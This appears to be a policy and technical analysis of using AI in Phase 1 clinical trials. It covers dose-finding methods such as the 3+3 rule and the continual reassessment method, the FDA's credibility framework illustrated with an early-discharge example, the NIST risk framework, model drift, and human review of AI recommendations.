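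The wider literature has the same gap between finding patients and enrolling them. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, reviewed 121 studies and found that AI screening tools caught about 91% of suitable patients on average. However, 77% of the studies used past data, and fewer than half applied the AI to an actual trial. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, describes a tool built specifically for Phase 1 cancer trials, but it has so far been tested only on synthetic patients. None of these studies shows AI filling a Phase 1 trial faster, and none deals with healthy volunteers.

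AI can also help earlier, when the sponsor writes the entry criteria. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes Trial Pathfinder, which uses records of past patients to estimate what would happen if a trial relaxed particular criteria. That could enlarge the pool of eligible patients for a late-phase cancer trial. But before a first-in-human study, no patients have taken the drug, so nobody can estimate from records which criteria are safe to drop.

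### Choosing a dose by the 3+3 rule

Phase 1 cancer trials usually raise the dose in steps until side effects become too severe. Before the trial, the investigators define which side effects are bad enough to count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, set out the traditional 3+3 rule:

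1. Treat three people at the current dose. If none has a DLT, move up to the next dose.
2. If one has a DLT, treat three more people at the same dose. If none of the new three has one, move up.
3. If two or more people at a dose have a DLT, stop, and declare the dose below it the maximum tolerated dose.

If the true risk of a DLT at some dose is *p*, the dose passes when nobody in the first three has one, or when exactly one does and nobody in the next three does. The chance is

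(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

For a dose with a 30% risk this is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49%.

| True risk of a DLT | Chance that the dose passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Whether 49% is too high or too low depends on how much risk is acceptable. Investigators often aim for a DLT risk between 20% and 35%, since an aggressive cancer can justify severe side effects. If a 30% risk is too dangerous for the patients, the rule allows escalation past such a dose about half the time, but if 30% is the target, it rejects the right dose about half the time and a weaker one is tested in Phase 2. The rule doesn't include a target risk, so it can't be adjusted to make either error less likely. It also doesn't use the trial's results from other doses.

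Even so, the 3+3 design is still the mainstream method because it is simple, according to *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*. *Phase I study of the safety, tolerability, and potential therapeutic dose* describes a recent trial of a colorectal cancer drug that used the design to raise the dose from 12.5 to 100 mg a day in four steps.

### How the continual reassessment method works

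In 1990, statisticians proposed an alternative called the continual reassessment method (CRM). It assumes that risk rises with dose along a smooth curve and adjusts the curve as results come in, so each participant's result helps estimate the risk at every dose.

*A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* describes a leukemia trial in which the investigators chose five daily doses (0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square meter of body surface) and guessed that the risks of dose-limiting toxicity were 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%. They aimed for a risk of 33%. After each group of three patients, a computer updated the risk estimates for all five doses, and the recommendation for the next group was the dose whose estimated risk was closest to 33%.

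The update uses Bayes' theorem, which a simplified example with invented patients can illustrate. Suppose there are only three possible curves. In the first, the investigators' guesses are right. In the second, the drug is more toxic, and each risk is the square root of the guess (33% becomes 57%). In the third, it is less toxic, and each risk is the square of the guess (33% becomes 11%). Before the trial, each curve has a weight of one-third. After each result, the computer multiplies each curve's weight by the probability of that result under that curve, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The estimated risk at a dose is the weighted average of the three curves' risks at that dose. The full method does the same with a continuous range of curves.

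Suppose the first nine patients, three at each of the lowest doses, have no DLTs. The mild curve's weight rises to 68% and the toxic curve's falls to 3%. The dose closest to the target is now 6 mg. But many trials forbid skipping an untested dose, so the next three patients get 5 mg, and two of them have a DLT.

| Dose | Estimate before the trial | After nine patients with no DLTs | After two DLTs in three patients at 5 mg |
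|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| 1 mg | 14% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 mg | 19% | 7% | 15% |
| 5 mg | 34% | 19% | 31% |
| 6 mg | 49% | 33% | 47% |

The 3+3 rule would end the trial now and select 3 mg. The CRM estimates a 31% risk at 5 mg, which is closer to the target than its estimate for any other dose, so it recommends treating more patients at 5 mg. It can also update its estimates after each patient. If the next patient at 5 mg had a DLT, the estimated risk at that dose would rise to 36%, and if not, it would fall to 28%.

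If the investigators' original guesses were exactly correct, the 3+3 rule would select 5 mg, the right dose in this example, in only about 26% of trials. It would select 3 mg, which carries less than half the intended risk, in about 41%. Wheeler and colleagues report that many comparisons have found the CRM more likely to pick the correct dose, and that it also treats more participants at or near that dose.

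Still, a doctor who has just seen two of three patients become severely ill may not want to give a fourth the same dose. In practice clinicians can overrule the model, though Wheeler and colleagues list the fear that they can't among the reasons for the method's slow uptake. In *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a Pfizer cancer trial, a similar Bayesian model ruled out any dose with a 25% or greater risk of overdosing, but the decision to escalate also depended on laboratory results, drug levels in the blood and other evidence.

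### What newer AI adds to dosing

The best recent test of a learned dosing policy is a simulation. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained a neural network on simulated trials to choose whether to raise, keep or lower the dose after each group of three patients. The network gained a point if the trial ended with the right answer, lost a point if it didn't, and lost another 0.05 points for every DLT. Yuan then compared it with the CRM and three other established designs on 5,000 new simulated trials.

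| | Network with a penalty for DLTs | Network without the penalty | Four established designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 56–57% | 60–61% | 59–60% |
| DLTs per trial | 6.5–7.0 | 9.1–9.8 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Patients at an unsafe dose | 18–19% | 32–36% | 27–29% |

The network caused fewer dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) when its training penalized them, but it was somewhat less accurate, and Yuan doesn't claim that it is better overall. The penalized version also mistakenly stopped 2–4% of trials when a safe dose existed, against about 1% for the established designs. The size of the penalty is an ethical choice, though it looks like a technical setting. A right answer scores two points more than a wrong one, so at 0.05 points per DLT, a right answer with up to 40 extra DLTs would score at least as well as a wrong one. A sponsor using such a tool should have to explain the size of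 the penalty to the FDA.

Language models might help at an earlier stage, by choosing which statistical design a trial should use. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 617 early-phase cancer trials, comparing their choices with those of an expert decision tree. With only a basic description of the trial, the models picked the right class of design 44% of the time on average. Adding detailed trial documents and facts that experts had inferred from them raised this to 81%, and adding the decision tree itself raised it to 87%. Because the reference answers came from the same tree, the last figure largely measures how well the models could follow it. One typical mistake was to assume that a trial had to find the right dose of two drugs when it was testing a new drug with a standard drug at a known dose. The five models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, which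 newer models have since overtaken, so the scores may be out of date.

AI may have more to offer as choosing a dose gets harder. In 2021 the FDA launched Project Optimus, which pushes cancer researchers to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm instead of the highest dose patients can tolerate. Finding that dose means weighing tumor responses, slow or mild side effects and drug levels together. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 722 papers on dose-finding methods. Model-based designs such as the CRM accounted for more than 60% of the new designs, and rule-based ones such as 3+3 for less than 10%. Since 3+3 is still the usual choice in real trials, a lack of better methods doesn't seem to be holding the field back.

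### Does a 1990 statistical method count as AI?

Read literally, the federal definition of AI that the FDA adopted covers the CRM. People set an objective (a 33% risk), the computer takes in the results and automatically fits a model to them, and the model produces a recommendation. The 3+3 rule falls outside the definition because it doesn't involve fitting a model, and a nurse could apply it from memory.

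The computer running a CRM arguably builds a model, even though people choose the curve's general shape and the starting guesses. People also choose the structure of a neural network, and training then adjusts its numbers. The CRM may adjust only one number where a large network adjusts billions, but the definition sets no minimum.

The literature is no clearer about what counts as AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmaceutical Formulation and Dosage Calculations*, a review, includes the CRM and the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), in which staff compare the DLT rate with boundaries that statisticians worked out beforehand. The Pfizer trial's report calls its dosing model a Bayesian analysis. It mentions AI only in a disclosure about the writing of the report, which says that a company tool drafted the methods section. The dosing system CURATE.AI fits a quadratic equation to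 each patient's responses, according to *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*. *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer* calls the system "not a conventional AI platform".

Whether the CRM counts as AI affects what the pilot could show, because the FDA asked whether to compare the pilot's trials with "concurrent non-AI trials". If the CRM counts, a sponsor could join with a method that statisticians have studied for 36 years, and the FDA would learn little. (The agency formally recognized BOIN as fit for purpose in 2021.) If it doesn't count, the non-AI group could still consist mostly of 3+3 trials, and a neural network could outperform them without being any better than the CRM.

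An AI tool should therefore be compared with the best existing method, whether or not that method is called AI. When deciding which tools to admit to the pilot, the FDA could ask what each tool is used to decide and whether the agency already knows how to judge it, instead of asking whether it counts as AI.

### Watching for safety problems

A monitoring model would read laboratory results, vital signs and clinical notes, estimate how often each kind of harm would normally occur, and send an alert when the rate in the trial differs from that estimate. ACRO wants safety signal detection among the pilot's priorities. It suggests that the pilot's first group of participants use AI to monitor safety in cancer trials, which would test the data feeds, the protection of blinding and the audit trail before anyone tries riskier kinds of automation. It also sees a more routine use for AI in reconciling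 side-effect reports now held in several systems.

The harder part is knowing what to expect, because a Phase 1 trial has so few people. One approach is to start with a prior, an estimate from outside the trial that the results then adjust. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) aimed to get reliable estimates from fewer participants by prompting language models to produce priors for side effects from general clinical knowledge. These outperformed priors from a traditional pooling of past studies, and Llama 3.3 did best, even when it wasn't told the disease. The result concerns statistical estimation, so it doesn't show whether a model monitoring a live early-phase trial would catch a dangerous reaction sooner.

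A prior can also hide a problem. Suppose it carries as much weight as 20 earlier patients, two of whom had liver damage, and two of the first six participants in the new trial have it. The rate in the trial is 33%, but the combined estimate is (2 + 2) / (20 + 6), or 15%, which might not trigger an alert. That would avoid a false alarm if the two cases were due to chance, but delay a real one if the drug is harder on the liver than its predecessors. Priors have the most influence in early-phase trials, because there are few results to outweigh them, but they are also least reliable there, because the drug is new. A fair test would run the model silently alongside the usual safety review and record which detected each problem first and how often the model raised a false alarm.

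### Go/no-go decisions and digital twins

When an early trial has no control group, the sponsor has to guess how the participants would have done without the drug. Unlearn's digital twins replace that guess with a prediction for each participant. The sponsor's team still makes the decision.

This improves on the usual benchmark, the average result of past patients. If the 20 people in a trial are younger than most patients with the disease, the historical average will make the drug look better than it is, while a twin can account for their age. Unlearn also proposes using the predictions to check data quality. If results at one hospital keep differing from the predictions while results elsewhere match, the hospital may have a faulty machine or an untrained rater, and the sponsor could find out weeks or months before the final analysis.

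The main statistical objection is that the predictions can be wrong in the same direction for everyone. Suppose 20 people with a muscle disease take a drug for six months. Their digital twins predict an average loss of 6 points on a strength scale without the drug, and the participants lose 4, so the drug appears to save 2 points. But the model was trained on older records, and physiotherapy has improved since. Without the drug, the participants would have lost only 4.5 points. The drug's real effect is 0.5 points, and the other 1.5 are prediction error.

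Enrolling more people wouldn't fix this. If individual results typically vary by 6 points around the average, the standard error is about 1.3 points with 20 participants (6/√20) and about 0.4 with 200. The larger trial would still show a benefit of about 2 points, and the sponsor would be more confident in it. A randomized control group avoids the problem because its members get the same physiotherapy as everyone else.

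Unlearn accepts much of this, writing that a twin "does not stand in for a randomized control". The company says the benchmark adds to the planned analysis and helps teams make better-informed decisions earlier. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* goes further, describing simulated control groups as a way to reduce the number of participants a trial needs.

The objection is much weaker when a trial has a control group. Statisticians can then use the predictions to explain some of the natural variation between participants, and an error that affects both groups equally cancels out. If the predictions correlate at 0.5 with the real outcomes, this adjustment reduces the number of participants needed by about 0.5², or a quarter. Unlearn cites a 2022 qualification from the European Medicines Agency and supportive 2023 FDA guidance as evidence of regulatory acceptance.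 Both concern this kind of adjustment in randomized trials, so they lend little support to using twins as the only comparison in a small trial.

Unlearn also wants to build a twin of the entire trial, a simulation that updates as Phase 1 results arrive and helps design Phase 2 before Phase 1 ends. It could suggest which patients to enroll and how large the next study should be. But if a drug shrinks tumors in 4 of 20 patients, the true response rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. Simulating thousands of Phase 2 trials can help the sponsor see how that uncertainty affects its plans. The simulation can narrow the range only by using information from other drugs or other patients, and the objection about biased predictions then applies again.

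Unlearn's post gives no example of a twin improving an early-phase go/no-go decision. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since a company that drops a drug rarely finds out whether it would have worked. Twins also can't help the FDA decide whether a Phase 1 study may proceed, because each twin is based on an enrolled participant, and nobody has enrolled at that point.

### Which uses belong in the pilot?

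The FDA also asked whether some uses of AI should have priority. PhRMA wants trials from different therapeutic areas, with priority for "broadly applicable examples that can generate near-term learnings", as Al-Faruque quotes it. BIO wants uses that fit the FDA's existing authority and decision-making role, and would leave wider uses of AI to a separate consultation.

PhRMA's and BIO's approaches differ most on recruitment. Recruitment suits PhRMA's approach because nearly every trial needs participants, the tools are already in use, and a pilot could measure enrollment within months. BIO's approach would probably exclude it, because a sponsor doesn't ask the FDA which software it may use to search for patients. The agency reviews who may enter the trial and whether participants are safe, and a search tool changes neither as long as people check its suggestions. BIO's approach would include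 dose escalation and safety monitoring, since both affect whether the FDA lets a trial go ahead, but not a sponsor's private decision to drop a drug.

PhRMA and BIO partly agree. PhRMA also asked the FDA to consider whether a use "will advance regulatory decision-making", which is close to BIO's condition and counts against a tool used only for recruitment. A practical drawback of BIO's approach is that it would direct the pilot toward dosing, where an error could injure someone and where the best recent evidence for a learned policy comes from simulated patients.

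ACRO proposes a compromise in which the pilot is open to all therapeutic areas, but each participant names one primary use of AI, states how risky it is and sets its measures in advance. ACRO's priority list includes both recruitment and dose escalation, though ACRO would require human review and predefined rules for dose escalation. ACRO's members would do much of the recruitment work, so a broad list suits them. Still, requiring one declared use per participant would make the results easier to interpret, whichever list the FDA chose.

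## When an AI model can be relied on for a stated purpose

If the FDA judges each AI tool by what it helps decide, the agency needs a way to work out how much evidence each use requires. For the pilot, the FDA plans to draw on its January 2025 draft guidance and on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The draft guidance gives a method for judging one model in one use, while the NIST framework helps a whole organization manage AI risks and has no pass-or-fail test for models.

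### Context of use and credibility

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines a model's context of use as its specific role and scope in answering a stated question. Credibility is trust in the model's performance for that context of use. A sponsor builds this trust by collecting evidence. A model is therefore credible only for a particular use. For example, software that reads scans well enough to help a radiologist may not be good enough to replace one.

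The FDA says that in writing the draft it drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions involving AI since 2016, and on more than 800 comments on two earlier discussion papers. It adapted the main concepts from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The method has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, meaning the decision or concern that the model addresses.
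2. Define the context of use, including whether other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is. Decision consequence depends only on the question, so it stays the same whether the model makes the decision or only advises.

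The FDA gives two examples of how a model's risk depends on its influence and on the consequence of an error. In a factory, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high, but the staff's measurements keep the model's influence low. The FDA rates the risk as medium. In a clinical trial, a model alone decides which participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high.

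The FDA takes both examples only as far as step 3, because the later steps depend on the details of each program.

### A worked example: going home early

Suppose a drug sometimes causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure within 24 hours. In earlier studies, 6% of participants had this reaction, and everyone stayed in the clinic for the full 24 hours. The company has built a model that estimates each person's risk from their age, weight, and blood tests and blood pressure readings from the first six hours. In its next Phase 1 trial, the company wants to use the model to send low-risk participants home after six hours, though at first its estimates will only be advisory.

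**Step 1.** The question is which participants can leave after six hours with little risk of a reaction at home.

**Step 2.** The model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups. Its scope is limited because a doctor examines each participant, completes a checklist, looks at the model's rating and then decides.

**Step 3.** The consequence is high, since someone could collapse at home. If the doctor relies mainly on the examination and the checklist, the influence is low and the risk is medium, as with the vials.

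**Step 4.** The company describes the model and its data, and plans a test. It has records of 400 past participants and uses 300 of them to build the model, some for training (setting the model's internal numbers) and some for tuning (choosing between versions). It keeps the other 100, which come from a study at a different hospital, for the test. The FDA wants test data to be independent in this way because a model can do well on familiar cases without having learned anything that applies to new ones. When a person works with the model, the FDA also wants the two tested together. The company therefore sets the criterion that doctors who see the rating must not send home more people who later have a reaction than doctors who don't see it.

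**Step 5.** Six of the 100 people in the test had a reaction. The model rated 60 people low-risk, none of whom had a reaction, and 40 high-risk, including all six who did. Doctors then reviewed the same records. Without the ratings, they would have sent home 50 people, two of whom had a reaction. With the ratings, they would have sent home 55, one of whom had a reaction. The model had rated that person high-risk, but the doctor overruled the rating, a mistake that a test of the model alone would have missed.

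**Step 6.** The company reports the results, their statistical uncertainty, and any departures from the plan. For example, if the plan was to include everyone from the test hospital but the company left out eight people who had missed a blood test, it should say so. Even one or two reactions among those eight could change the results.

**Step 7.** The company and the FDA decide whether the model is good enough to advise. The difference between one reaction and two is too small to prove that the ratings help. But the company met its criterion and a doctor still examines everyone, so the FDA might agree, perhaps on condition that participants stay near the clinic overnight and answer a phone call that evening.

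### When the model decides alone

Now suppose the company removes the doctor's decision, so that everyone the model rates as low-risk goes home. The model and its test results haven't changed, but the context of use has, so the company has to return to step 2. The model's influence is now high, and so is the model risk. For high-risk models, the FDA says it may request everything on its list for step 4 and more. It also says the performance criteria should be stricter, but doesn't specify how strict.

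A test with no reactions among 60 low-risk people is too small to show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate of reactions in this group is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* people is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Low-risk people in the test, none with a reaction | Highest plausible rate of reactions |
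|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The company can be confident only that the rate is below about 5%, compared with 6% among all participants. By the same reasoning, a model that caught all six reactions might catch only 61% in the long run. The model clearly does better than chance, but nobody is now able to notice its mistakes.

If the company and the FDA agreed on a limit of 1%, the test would need about 300 low-risk people with no reactions. Since the model rates 60% of people as low-risk, the company would need about 500 participants, far more than the 20 to 80 in a usual Phase 1 trial. It would have to combine many trials, perhaps of related drugs, and show that those drugs cause the reaction in a similar way. It could collect the data safely by running the model but keeping everyone for the full 24 hours until the test was over.

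The company would also need evidence about situations that the doctor used to handle. A doctor who sees an implausibly low blood pressure reading in a participant who seems well will check whether the cuff has slipped. A model working alone needs a rule for missing or implausible readings, such as keeping the person in the clinic, and the company needs to test that rule.

If the evidence falls short, the FDA lists five possible outcomes at step 7:

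- The sponsor adds other evidence to reduce the model's influence, for example by bringing back the doctor's examination.
- It tests the model more rigorously or adds more development data.
- It introduces controls, such as housing low-risk participants next to the clinic with a blood pressure monitor.
- It changes the modeling approach.
- It gives up the context of use or revises it, perhaps by allowing early discharge only at the lowest doses.

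Having a doctor review the model's output again is usually the easiest of these options, so the method will probably push AI in early-phase trials toward advisory roles. The lower risk rating is justified only if the doctor actually evaluates the model's ratings, because the model still has a high influence if the doctor always accepts them.

### Recruitment tools and other uses outside the draft

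The FDA's draft doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs. It also doesn't cover AI used to make operations more efficient, such as by managing internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a submission, as long as that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

Whether the draft covers a recruitment tool therefore depends on how people use it. If the tool ranks possible participants and staff check every suggestion against the entry criteria, it mostly saves time and is probably outside the draft. If it reads kidney test results and admits people whom nobody checks, the draft would apply, because a mistake could put someone with failing kidneys on a drug that the kidneys have to clear.

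A patient search tool could make a trial's results less reliable even if everyone it finds is eligible. It may work best on patients with complete records, who may also be younger or fitter than average, so the trial could underestimate how often the drug causes side effects. The FDA encourages sponsors to ask early if they are unsure whether the draft covers their tool.

A sponsor's private decision to drop a drug also seems to fall outside the draft's scope, because the draft concerns the FDA's decisions and what companies do to comply with its rules. Yet the pilot could include tools for recruitment and for sponsors' go/no-go decisions. For some of these tools, the NIST framework might be the only one of the two standards that applies.

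### The guidance is still a draft

The FDA has not finalized the guidance. The FDA's page for it is labeled "Not for implementation", which fits poorly with the agency's plan to apply it in the pilot. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, whose entries run to 20 October 2026. The FDA drug center's page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still describes the guidance as a draft. Even final guidance isn't binding, and a sponsor can use another approach that satisfies the law.

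In January 2026, the FDA published principles for good AI practice, which it developed with European regulators, and a draft on Bayesian methods, which is relevant to dosing models such as the CRM. In July, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug center planned supplemental guidance on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The center doesn't have to follow its published plans.

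It isn't clear who would finalize the 2025 draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, the draft's contact for the drug center, as saying it is now unclear who leads AI efforts across the FDA. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. A final version might have a different title, because the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

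### New hospitals, new patients and model drift

A model that works in one hospital may fail in another because of ordinary differences in procedure. If one hospital takes blood two hours after the dose and the other takes it four hours after, the same test result can mean something different at each. ACRO warns that a pilot limited to well-resourced sites would test AI only in the best conditions, and asks the FDA to include community and independent sites in later phases. It also suggests testing one vendor's tool with several sponsors and at several sites to find out whether the tool needs adjusting for each.

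A model can become less safe when it is used on different patients, even if it is just as good at distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk ones. Suppose the early-discharge model flags 90% of the people who will have a reaction and correctly rates 64% of those who won't as low-risk. The company first uses it in healthy volunteers, 6% of whom have a reaction, and then in patients with heart disease, 20% of whom do.

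| Per 1,000 participants | Healthy volunteers | Patients with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have a reaction | 60 | 200 |
| Reactions the model misses | 6 | 20 |
| People it rates as low-risk | 608 | 532 |
| Rate of reactions among them | 1.0% | 3.8% |

The risk to people who go home has nearly quadrupled, although the model's accuracy by these two measures is unchanged. A problem in a smaller group may also not show up in the overall results. If only 10 of the 60 low-risk people in the original test were over 65, and none of those 10 had a reaction, that can't rule out a reaction rate of up to 26% in that age group.

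Model drift is a change in a model's performance over time. One cause is data drift, the FDA's term for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. A Phase 1 trial can cause data drift because each new group is planned to get a higher dose. If the model learned from people taking 10 to 40 mg, its ratings at 80 mg are extrapolations. The sponsor should expect to test the model again as the dose rises.

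The FDA's draft gives less guidance on maintaining models over time than an early-phase trial needs. Its section on the subject uses manufacturing as the main example and notes that the agency typically assesses AI results from a single point in time. For manufacturing, the draft recommends choosing performance measures, deciding how often to check them and setting triggers for retesting. A trial could use the same approach.

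Waiting for bad outcomes would be a poor way to detect drift in a small trial. If 30 participants go home early, the chance of at least one reaction is 26% at the original rate of 1.0% and 69% at 3.8%, so the presence or absence of a reaction wouldn't prove whether the model had become worse. A sponsor can learn more, and sooner, by comparing new participants' ages, doses and blood tests with those in the training data. A jump in the share of people rated as low-risk, say from 60% to 85%, would also be a reason to suspend early discharge.

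ACRO wants patient groups and investigators to take part in formal reviews of drift, incidents and changes that could affect trial participants' risk. It also wants each pilot participant to describe a rollback procedure for returning to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

### What the NIST framework adds

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for organizations of any size in any industry. It divides AI risk management into four functions. The examples below apply them to the early-discharge model.

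| Function | What the organization does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibilities | Names someone who can switch the model off |
| Map | Studies the setting and what could go wrong | Notes that participants who live alone may get no help |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks | Counts reactions among people who go home early |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and acts on them | Suspends early discharge if someone has a reaction at home |

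In the NIST framework, governing applies to all of an organization's AI, while the other three functions can apply to a single system. A company could have excellent policies but a model that misses half of all reactions, or an accurate model but no plan for a security breach. The Crowell & Moring alert says the NIST approach may raise the standard by requiring sponsors to show how they govern a tool over time as well as how accurate it is.

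The framework also lists seven traits of trustworthy AI. A sponsor that had followed the FDA's draft would already have evidence on some of them.

| NIST's trait | Evidence from the FDA's seven steps |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Results on independent test data |
| Safe | The model risk and the controls that reduce it |
| Secure and resilient | Little, since the draft leaves out cybersecurity |
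| Accountable and transparent | How the sponsor built the model, but not who answers for its errors |
| Explainable and interpretable | The model's inputs and structure, and the reasons for choosing it |
| Privacy-enhanced | How the sponsor stores and controls data, but not whether privacy protections are adequate |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Possible bias in the data and the model's known limitations |

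NIST is now revising the framework. NIST says the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's description of the instruction doesn't mention fairness or bias, so that trait may stay in the framework. The FDA's notice links to the framework without naming a version, so a sponsor could start the pilot under one version and finish under another. The FDA also asks in the notice how to assess fairness across demographic and clinical subgroups. Sponsors have a medical reason to check this whatever NIST decides, since older people, for example, clear many drugs more slowly.

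### How much documentation is enough?

According to Al-Faruque, BIO asked how much documentation a sponsor would need to show alignment with the NIST framework. The framework doesn't specify an amount, because NIST left organizations free to apply it in their own way. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes a supplement for generative AI and plans for another on critical infrastructure, but nothing specific to clinical trials, so the FDA would have to set the requirement itself.

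The FDA could ask for full documentation on all seven traits, which would make companies easier to compare. A large drug company may already have most of this material, but a biotechnology firm with 15 employees would have to write it or pay someone to. Crowell & Moring warns of expensive "box-checking" that does little to reduce risk.

A lighter option is to accept the credibility report as evidence for the traits it covers and ask for a few more pages on security, privacy and accountability. ACRO proposes that each participant submit a validation plan and a short model card listing the model's intended use, data sources, claimed performance, and how it will be monitored and rolled back. ACRO also wants participants to state in advance how well a model must perform before anyone uses it. The card might be nearly enough for a low-risk tool, but a model that sends people home by itself would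 need the full credibility report.

### Earlier assessments and third-party tools

PhRMA asked the FDA to judge AI by its purpose, which is what the context of use is for. It also suggested that the agency consider whether anyone has already assessed a tool for the proposed context of use when judging the tool's maturity. That would avoid repeated work and help the pilot produce results quickly.

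The phrase "for the proposed context of use" is an important limit, because an assessment of the early-discharge model in healthy volunteers at 20 mg provides little evidence of how reliable it would be in patients with heart disease at 80 mg. Favoring tools with a track record would also help companies that could afford the earlier assessments, and the FDA would learn less from tools it already understands. It seems reasonable to ask for less new evidence when a tool has already been assessed for the same use, but not to make an earlier assessment a condition for entering the pilot.

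PhRMA also wants the pilot to explore ways to help sponsors choose third-party tools. In its draft, the FDA asks for a model's structure, its training data and, if it builds on a pre-trained model, the data used to train that model. A sponsor that buys a model may not know how the vendor built it, and a small company using a commercial language model may be unable to get this information. The FDA seems aware of the problem, since it asked for measures of transparency that would work for both sponsors' own systems and proprietary ones.

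Independent testing can partly make up for missing information about a model. A sponsor can run a vendor's model on cases the vendor has never seen and measure its errors without knowing how it works. But if the sponsor doesn't know what was in the training data, it can't always be sure that the cases are new to the model or predict which patients the model will handle badly.

The vendor may also update the model during a trial, so that the sponsor's test results are for a version no longer in use. Crowell & Moring advises sponsors to negotiate enforceable rights over versions, monitoring and audits. For a short Phase 1 trial, the simplest protection is to keep one version throughout and test any urgent update before using it on participants.

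The FDA already has programs through which sponsors and others, such as vendors, can seek to qualify an AI tool for drug development. The pilot could test whether qualifying a tool once, for a narrow use, spares later sponsors most of the work. Each sponsor would still need to check that its patients, doses and equipment fit that use.

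## Governance: who decides, who discloses and who answers for errors

Even a reliable model needs governance, which here means deciding who makes each decision, what record they keep, whom they tell about the AI, and who answers for a mistake. In its notice, the FDA says that AI in trials should be "accountable", but it doesn't say who should be accountable for what. PhRMA and BIO both asked the agency to specify this before companies sign up.

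### Human review and autonomous decisions

BIO asked how the FDA would distinguish AI that supports a human decision from AI that decides by itself. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the AI's output before it affects a decision, whereas an autonomous system's output takes effect without review. A trial could also use something in between, as these ways of setting a participant's next dose show.

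| How the trial sets the dose | What could stop a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|
| The doctor writes down a dose, then sees the model's | A disagreement between the two |
| The model recommends a dose and the doctor approves or rejects it | The doctor's attention |
| The model's dose goes ahead unless the doctor objects within an hour | The doctor's attention, if the doctor is free that hour |
| The model's dose goes ahead | Limits built into the software |

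Suppose a trial uses the arrangement in the second row, and its records show that the doctor approved all 40 of the model's recommendations, usually within four seconds. That is too little time to check a participant's blood tests, so if the approval was the only check, the model was setting the doses. But the doctor may have examined each participant and read the chart beforehand, and most of the recommendations may have been to leave the dose unchanged.

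The unbroken run of 40 approvals is weaker evidence that the doctor is inattentive than it seems. If the model recommends a wrong dose 5% of the time and an attentive doctor catches 80% of those errors, the doctor will reject 4% of recommendations. The chance of 40 approvals in a row is then 0.96^40, or about 20%. The chance of 100 is about 2%, so the sponsor should start to worry if the run gets that long.

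A better test is whether the doctor catches bad recommendations. Before the trial, the sponsor could give the doctor a set of past cases with wrong doses planted in ten of them. A doctor who catches only two is not reviewing the recommendations, however long they spend on each case, but one who catches nine is. During the trial, the sponsor could switch to the arrangement in the first row, though this would take some of the doctor's time.

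Under the FDA's draft guidance, a model would still have high influence if reviewers always accepted its advice. The White House takes a similar view of the government's own AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the president's budget office to all federal agencies, Vought (2025) says that a use of AI can count as "high-impact" with or without human oversight. For the pilot, it would make sense to treat a dosing tool as autonomous until the sponsor has shown that its reviewers catch the tool's errors.

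### How often people accept bad advice

Doctors can follow bad advice from AI even after being trained to use it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group's accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations.

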